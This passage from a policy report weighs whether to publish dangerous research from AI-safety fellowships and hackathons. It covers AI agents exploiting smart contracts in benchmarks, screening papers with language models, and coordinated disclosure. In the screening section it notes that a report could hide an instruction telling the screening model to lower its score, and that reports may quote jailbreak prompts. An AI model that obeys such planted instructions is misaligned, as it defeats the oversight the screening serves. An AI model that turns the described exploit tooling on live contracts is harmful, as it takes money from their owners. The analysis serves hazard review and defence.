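None of the four programmes publicly describes a way to appeal a publication decision. A fellow can argue with a mentor, but doing so may put funding or a job at risk. MATS relies partly on the mentor's evaluation when it decides who gets a funded extension, and more than 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full time. These risks could discourage a fellow from objecting that a paper is too dangerous to publish as much as from objecting that the reviewers are too strict. MATS has let people change mentors. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* reports that several did so because their research interests had diverged,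 but it doesn't mention disputes about publication.

### AI agents that steal from smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep together. It can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules without anyone approving each payment. A school could use one to collect the money for a raffle and pay the winner. The code is often public, so anyone can look for mistakes, and someone who finds one may be able to take the money.

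In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study of how much AI agents could steal in this way. It was a joint project of MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and MATS hosted both lead authors. The researchers built a benchmark, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an agent got a private copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a program that profited from it. The researchers never tested an attack on a live blockchain, so nobody lost money.

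Ten AI models together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%), taking a simulated $550.1 million. The models might have read about some of these attacks during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these (56%), worth up to $4.6 million. The success rate was about the same, which suggests the models weren't mainly remembering old attacks.

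The dollar figures are less reliable than the success rates. Two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million, which leaves less than $400,000 for the other 17. Xiao and colleagues report that simulated revenue doubled every 1.3 months, but this trend must depend heavily on which models solved those two contracts. They also conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. The benchmark leaves out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people, so agents could probably have carried out a smaller share of all thefts.

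The researchers then had agents search copies of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. In this test, run on October 3, 2025, the agents found two new flaws worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so a thief would have made $218, before counting the work of building the system.

Testing on a copy was less of a safeguard here, because an attack that works on an exact copy of a live contract should also work on the original. The researchers now had two such attacks. The developers of one contract did not reply. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a blockchain security group, an anonymous outsider recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract, and four days after the agent discovered the flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

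In December the researchers released the benchmark, the attack code for both new flaws, and a record of an agent attacking a contract that thieves had already robbed. They promised that the full harness, the software that sets an agent to work on a contract, would follow within weeks. They acknowledged the dual-use concern but argued that attackers already had strong financial incentives to build such tools, and that defenders could use the benchmark to find and fix flaws first. Xiao and colleagues don't say who reviewed this decision or whether they withheld anything.

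Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) released the harness on May 22, 2026, with *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had decided not to release the model generally, largely because it was so good at this kind of work. On an updated version of the benchmark, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

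### Apart's 2024 test of hacking skills

Apart released an older benchmark, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, in 2024, so there has been more time to see the effects of publishing it. It has 15 exercises in which an AI agent tries to break into a practice system. The researchers tested 14 models in 80 configurations. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus completed some complex attacks without help, while smaller models failed most of the exercises.

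Two of the findings are still useful to anyone reviewing a similar study, because they show that a low score in a student's report is not good evidence that the model is harmless. Small changes to the instructions or the practice system altered the results a lot, so a model that failed might have succeeded with a different setup. OpenAI's o1 models also did badly because their safety filters blocked them.

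The researchers built 3CB because they thought existing tests by AI companies and governments often lacked transparency, so it made sense for them to be open. Apart Research's public repository for 3CB includes instructions for running the exercises. Inspect Evals, a library of tests on the UK government's code-sharing page, also includes a packaged version, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*.

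Newer tests have overtaken it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on simulated industrial controls. Cheng and colleagues describe two more tests. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Mythos Preview took full control of that software in 21 cases. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in widely used software. Mythos Preview exploited 157 as intended, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Developers had already fixed all the flaws in both tests, so publishing the results endangers only people who haven't updated their software.

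Publishing a test also makes it less useful. 3CB introduced new exercises so that models could not have memorised the answers, but once the exercises were online, later models could train on them. For this reason, the security company Irregular keeps the tasks in its own test, *CyScenarioBench*, private and describes the method instead. An organiser who is unsure whether a test is dangerous therefore has a second reason to keep its questions private, which applies even if people disagree about the danger.

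### Which defenders need which results

The usual argument for release is that defenders can't fix problems they don't know about, but different defenders need different things. A lawmaker needs to know that AI agents can steal from smart contracts, an AI company needs a way to test its models, and a developer needs a tool that checks a contract before any money goes into it.

Smart contracts are a good case for public release because they have many developers, some of whom can't be identified, as Xiao and colleagues found when they tried to warn two of them. A private mailing list could not reach those people. Apart could more easily have shared 3CB privately, since the main users of a test for AI models are AI companies and government institutes, which are few and easy to find. But a private test would have been harder for other researchers to check, and transparency was the reason for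 building it.

Defenders must also be able to act on what they learn. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* presents a similar benchmark that scores AI agents on detecting, repairing and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*, GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit more than 70% of the critical flaws, but repairing flaws was still a major weakness of the agents. A developer can still use an agent to find flaws and then repair them by hand, but a thief may be able to automate more of the work.

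It is unclear how many developers have used SCONE-bench. The only use that Cheng and colleagues describe is Anthropic's own testing of its models.

The attack code for the two new flaws is the hardest part of the release to justify. The money in one contract was already safe, and nobody could reach the developer of the second. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether anyone repaired the second contract, so the code might have worked on money that arrived there later. It might also work on other contracts with the same flaw. The sums were small, but describing the flaws without the code would have supported the study's conclusion almost as well.

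### Would attackers have managed without it?

Other people would almost certainly have found the two new flaws without the researchers' publication. A thief found one and a well-meaning outsider apparently found the other, both before the researchers published anything.

There is less evidence that thieves already had a comparable tool. Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier efforts to build AI systems that attack smart contracts, and EVMbench, which anyone can download for free, followed in February 2026. Under Nonlinear's procedure, there would be little reason to hide a tool this common. But researchers and companies built all of these in the open, so they don't show what thieves had. And if each team releases its tool because it expects others to release theirs, the tools become common only because the teams chose to release them.

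The financial incentive was also weaker in October 2025 than the stated reason suggests, at least for someone searching thousands of contracts at random to make a $218 profit. Xiao and colleagues point out that a thief could save money by skipping contracts unlikely to have flaws and that AI models were getting cheaper. They were probably right that attackers would soon find such a tool worth building.

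The argument is stronger for 3CB because its exercises run on practice systems and cover standard categories of attack that security professionals have catalogued publicly. They would be much less useful to a criminal than software that looks for money in real contracts.

### Packaged tools and next year's models

The main argument for withholding a packaged tool is that novices would gain the most from it, because experts could build their own. Anthropic has described an experiment that partly supports this. AI models received a ready-made toolkit for attacking computer networks and, with little human guidance, all but one at least partly succeeded in simulating a well-known attack on a fuel pipeline company. The simulated networks had no active defences, so real ones should be harder to attack, and the experiment tested models rather than human novices.

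Evidence about how much AI helps novice hackers has changed quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND (2026) note that people in an earlier RAND study struggled with hacking tasks even with AI help, and that the benefit was not statistically significant. They conclude that by April 2026 AI agents had made cyberattacks possible for many more people, including those without special expertise.

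A novice with a good agent can get further with a released tool than before, but a good enough agent could also write the tool itself, in which case releasing it only saves the novice some time. ExploitBench's results suggest that a good harness still mattered in 2026 for models slightly behind the best. Besides Mythos Preview, only one model on the scoreboard ever took full control, in 2 of 41 cases and with the help of private add-on software. Most attackers would not have had access to Mythos Preview, so a good harness could have helped them substantially.

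The SCONE-bench harness is a packaged tool in this sense. It has the agent prove that a flaw is real by writing a working attack, so a thief could use it in nearly the same way as a developer checking a contract.

Nobody can take back a release, so reviewers also have to consider the models people will later use with it. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic was therefore restricting its strongest model while releasing a harness that would eventually work with equally strong models. That can be sensible if developers use the time in between to check their contracts. But a reviewer who tried the harness only with the models public that month would have underestimated what it could do.

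By contrast, models have improved so much since 3CB was published that its 15 exercises are now mostly of historical interest to both attackers and testers. Nobody seems to have traced a crime to either benchmark, but this is only mildly reassuring because criminals have no reason to disclose what software they used.

### Delays and deterred applicants

None of the four programmes appears to publish how long hazard review takes, how often it changes a paper or how many people it deters.

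The longest recorded delay in these two cases was in releasing the SCONE-bench harness. The study was public by December 11, 2025, when the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted it in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, so the harness, which the researchers had promised within weeks, took more than five months. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues explain the delay, which may have been due to a safety review, unfinished code or a decision to update the benchmark first.

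In a 2024 MATS survey of its former fellows, copied on Longterm Wiki, 10% thought that MATS had sped up their publications by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These answers cover the programme as a whole, so a fellow who saved six months through mentoring and lost one to hazard review would still report that MATS had made her faster. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Forum posts don't have to wait for a journal, so a review of two or three weeks would delay them proportionally much more than it would a journal article.

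According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, over 80% of Anthropic's fellows in one early cohort produced papers, so hazard review can't have stopped more than a fifth of them from doing so. It could still have removed important parts of the papers that did appear.

If applicants can't read a fellowship's publication rules, the rules themselves are unlikely to deter many of them, but uncertainty about the rules might. For example, a student who wants to study attacks on AI agents may need a publication to get her next job. If she can't find out whether the programme might stop her from publishing, she may choose a safer topic or apply elsewhere. Even a fairly strict rule could therefore attract applicants if it is clear.

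SPAR could test this, since people apply to projects individually and *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 of them. It could add a short paragraph about hazard review to a random half of the listings for projects that might need it, then compare how many people apply to each half and how experienced they are. Some people would presumably switch from one listing to another, which would exaggerate the effect, so SPAR would also need to ask applicants whether the paragraph had influenced their choice.

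## Automated screening and coordinated disclosure as additions to human review

A fellowship mentor can follow one project for months, while reviewers at a weekend hackathon get dozens of reports on the same night. Few people can judge whether a report on, for example, DNA screening is dangerous, and each judgement can take a long time. *What is Needed to Implement a Biosecurity Sequence Screening Program?*, by Battelle, which sells software for checking DNA orders, estimates that an expert can usually resolve a minor warning in minutes but may need several hours for a serious one.

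A language model could save some of this time by reading every report first and picking out those that need an expert. Coordinated disclosure could bring in the people who maintain the affected system, who probably know it better than any hackathon judge.

### Sorting reports with a language model

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tested automated sorting on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before journal review. They used only the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. A simple program searched these for terms such as the names of dangerous viruses and toxins, which left 2,361 papers. The researchers then gave the 1,000 most recent to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

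The model scored each paper from 0 (no evidence of concern) to 5 (explicit evidence) in 17 categories. Nine were based on the US definition of DURC and included making a disease more severe and helping a microbe infect new species. Three concerned pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The researchers devised the other five to pick up practical details, such as production methods, that might help someone misuse the work. A paper could score 3 on context alone, for example if the choice of laboratory animal implied a test of airborne spread.

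GPT-4.1 scored every paper three times, with the categories in a different order each time to reduce the effect of order. The researchers averaged the three scores and flagged the 232 papers (23.2%) with an average of at least 3 in any category.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they did no large-scale check against human judgement, and they report no figures for agreement with experts. It is therefore unknown how many of the 232 papers were dangerous, or how many dangerous papers scored below 3. One flagged paper studied how a bat coronavirus might spread to people, a research topic that is useful for public health. Sharma and colleagues cite it as an example of the system working, but a reviewer might call it a false alarm.

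They did test the model on 500 random bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 500 random papers from a website that mostly covers other sciences. Both groups scored close to zero. This shows that the model can tell research on dangerous microbes from unrelated work, which the keyword search could already do. The comparisons don't test whether the model can tell dangerous microbe research from harmless microbe research, which is what an organiser needs it to do.

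The model's consistency was also mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement among the three runs on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones. Eight of the 17 categories reached 0.67, and none reached 0.80. Agreement was lowest on ways to obtain a dangerous agent (0.33) and details useful for turning one into a weapon (0.40), which a reviewer deciding what to remove from a report would particularly want to find. Even perfect agreement would not show that the model was correct, since it could make the same mistake in all three runs.

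An AI event would have to adapt this system. The published keyword list covers pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons, so the students' library script would score zero. The Minnesota team's gene drive would also have passed unless its abstract mentioned a listed disease, because yeast and gene drives aren't on the list. An organiser with 85 reports could skip the keyword search and have a model read them all, including the code, which carries much of the danger at a hackathon. The categories would have to change too, perhaps to whether a tool works on live systems and how much skill it takes to run.

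GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and newer models would probably do better. An organiser could test this by having experts judge a few dozen past reports, then checking how often a newer model's judgments match theirs. The experts would first have to agree among themselves, which the reviewers of the iGEM projects often did not.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a model reads 1,000 papers, of which 10 are hazardous. It flags 90% of the hazardous papers and 10% of the harmless ones.

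| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct, because the model misclassifies the same proportion of harmless and hazardous papers, and there are 99 times as many harmless ones. A flagged student report is therefore probably harmless, and an organiser who automatically withheld every flagged paper would withhold 11 harmless ones for each hazardous one.

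The flags are still useful for deciding what to read first. At iGEM's estimate of a little over an hour per project, experts would need about 120 hours for the 108 flagged papers, compared with more than 1,100 hours for the full set.

False alarms are less of a problem at an event where more of the work is hazardous. If five of 85 hackathon reports were hazardous and the model had the same error rates, it would flag about 12 or 13 reports, of which four or five would be hazardous. Experts could read the flagged reports in about 14 hours, instead of about 96 hours for all 85. Two people could finish within the 61 hours that Apart's reviewers had in May 2024.

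Sorting also adds a way to miss hazards. If the model passes on 90% of the hazardous reports and an expert recognises 80% of those she reads, together they catch 72%. The organiser would do better to have someone at least skim every report and use the model as a second reader. If either could send a report for closer review, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch 98%. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers who skim will recognise fewer than 80%, and a person and a model may well overlook the same unfamiliar danger.

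Running the model several times and flagging a paper if any run flags it would catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms. If errors were independent across runs, three runs would catch nearly all 10 hazardous papers in the example but wrongly flag about 268 harmless ones. In practice, a model tends to repeat its errors on the same text, so the extra runs would change both numbers less.

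### Leaks and evasion

Sharma and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 publicly available papers, but an organiser would send unpublished reports, some chosen for review because they might be dangerous. The company that runs the model would receive the text and, depending on its terms, might store it or let staff read it. This matters less if the team used the same company's model to write the code, since the company may already have most of the material.

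An organiser can avoid sending reports to a company by running a downloadable model on their own computer. Sharma and colleagues tested one, gpt-oss:120b, on the same 1,000 papers. It was more consistent than GPT-4.1 in some categories and much less consistent in others. Its average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 average is hard to reconcile with a chart showing that nearly all of that model's scores were below 1. An organiser who switches models therefore can't assume that a score of 3 still means the same thing.

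The screening results also need protection, because a thief could use a list of reports ranked by danger to choose which to open first. Sharma and colleagues released their annotated dataset along with their prompts and scoring rules. The papers were public, but a ranked list still makes the worrying ones easier to find.

Publishing the prompts lets other researchers check the system, but it also lets authors test their abstracts and reword them until the score drops. The library students could call their script "a robustness study of free-text reservation fields" without writing anything false. Most teams would have no reason to do this unless a flag could make them lose a prize or delay publication.

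AI security reports are harder to screen automatically because they often quote text designed to manipulate a language model. The library report would contain dozens of prompts that get an assistant to break its rules, and the screening model would have to read them. A team could also hide an instruction telling the model to give the report a low score. Organisers who use a model as the only reader would be relying on the kind of system that the students had just learned to fool.

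### Telling the people who can fix a weakness

Coordinated disclosure can be slow. According to SRLabs' *Vulnerability disclosure best practices*, a security company's guide, a third party sometimes manages the process, and a finder may have to keep trying for months. ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), an international standard, describes coordination as especially important when a weakness affects several companies, because a fix announced by one could alert attackers that the others are vulnerable.

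Biosecurity researchers borrowed coordinated disclosure in 2023, when Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, working entirely on computers, found that free AI tools could redesign the poison ricin so that DNA companies' screening software no longer recognised it. Horvitz approached the DNA company Twist Bioscience, whose chief executive put him in touch with its head of biosecurity. Another large company's software also missed the redesigned proteins.

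In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team then used 72 proteins in all to check whether the fix worked for more than ricin. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, the confidential work with partners took 10 months. In about July 2024, the team notified the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members. *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work.

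Deciding what to publish took between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate, far longer than the first patch. Some advisers wanted full openness and others wanted strict secrecy, and *Science*'s peer reviewers asked for details that the team had withheld. The team eventually published the paper but restricted access to the redesigned sequences, the code that produced them, and the record of which ones the software caught.

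Researchers can request the restricted material from IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, by giving their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee reviews each request, and rejected applicants receive the reasons and can reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this service indefinitely. A hackathon organiser could quickly adopt the same three categories, but few could commit to handling requests for decades.

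The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC), hosted by IBBIS, now coordinates responses to weaknesses of this kind. It also maintains a shared definition of which DNA sequences are dangerous. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi explain in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that a weakness in one tool often exists in others, partly because the tools rely on the same public data. A student who warned only one company could therefore leave the rest exposed, so there is good reason to report through the consortium, which includes all the major tool providers.

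The SBRC has helped with several responses, including the Microsoft project and an Israeli study of toxin genes split into pieces. Alexanian and colleagues write that it has data-sharing agreements but is still setting up a permanent working group for disclosure. According to Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium*, a funding appeal, its money lasts until the end of 2026, and its staff until then consists of one full-time moderator, one part-time moderator and two research fellows. If a hackathon sent it 10 unchecked reports at once, they could take up much of the staff's week.

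Not all researchers restrict their findings this way. At CyberBio26, where Alexanian and colleagues presented their work, another team released a public test of DNA-screening software. According to the IEEE programme, one tool caught about 42% of the altered sequences and another about 10%. The programme's summary gives the reasons for releasing the test but doesn't mention whether the toolmakers had a chance to respond first.

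### Flaws in AI models

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is an example of careful disclosure. OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software privately, usually through the maintainer's security email or a private report on a code-sharing site. The report describes the harm, the affected versions and, where possible, how to reproduce the flaw. A security engineer reviews any flaw found by an automated system before OpenAI reports it. This would also be a sensible rule for students whose AI agent reports a discovery.

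OpenAI sets no fixed date for publishing a flaw. It normally waits for the maintainer's consent, but may publish earlier if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the maintainer doesn't respond. This flexibility suits a large company better than a student team, which may not know how long to wait for a reply before publishing.

The policy doesn't cover flaws that outsiders find in OpenAI's own models, so it doesn't tell a student where to report a prompt that defeats ChatGPT's safeguards. Students would need to look for each developer's rules on incoming reports, and a channel for ordinary software bugs may not accept such a prompt.

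Flaws in models are also harder to assign and repair than ordinary bugs. In the library example, the students could tell the library, the company that built its assistant or the developer of the underlying model. The library could stop the assistant from reading reservation comments that same day. The company could redesign the assistant so that comments can't change the waiting list. The developer could train the model to resist such wordings, which would also protect other customers, but this would take longer and might not stop a new wording. The students should probably start with the library and the company, because they can protect borrowers soonest.

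### Can a student team do this before the deadline?

Students can use a disclosure channel if they have enough time and help. The 2017 Lethbridge iGEM team, which had a season of several months and academic supervisors, did so with its disguised DNA orders.

A hackathon team could write a short private report on Sunday, but it could rarely expect a fix before the awards. Microsoft's first patch took a week or two, even though its chief scientific officer could reach the chief executive of a DNA company. The researchers who found flaws in two smart contracts never heard from either developer.

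The deadline need only apply to the judging. Judges can read a private version and award a prize before the public version is released. The Biorisk-gym team gave Apart similar access to its private files. Someone then has to follow up, and the organiser is better placed to do that than students who have returned to their classes. The organiser can also combine duplicate reports if several teams find the same weakness.

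Disclosure also depends on someone noticing a result that needs to be disclosed. Disclosure would not have helped with the Minnesota gene drive, which exploited no weakness in a product and had no maintainer to contact. People at risk from a persuasive chatbot or a tool that writes fake public comments can be warned, but no company can issue a patch that protects them.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

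AI companies have recently faced the same decisions with a much more serious discovery. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

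An ordinary patch cannot fix these weaknesses, because they are in the underlying mathematics. Users have to move to different cryptography, and the two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The public announcement gives other organisations a reason to move without revealing how the weaknesses work. However, it also lets attackers know that there are weaknesses to find, and since two companies found weaknesses separately, others may too. Secrecy therefore gives defenders extra time, but nobody can be sure how much.

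Anthropic had been much more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a widely used cipher. Publication allowed other cryptographers to check the work and put nobody in immediate danger, because neither attack affected any system in use. A student team could make the same distinction by asking whether anyone currently relies on what it has broken.

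The government's role would be harder for a hackathon to copy. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer, and that the government asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether they all did. A student team has no such contacts, and might learn that a government wanted a result kept quiet only after publishing it.
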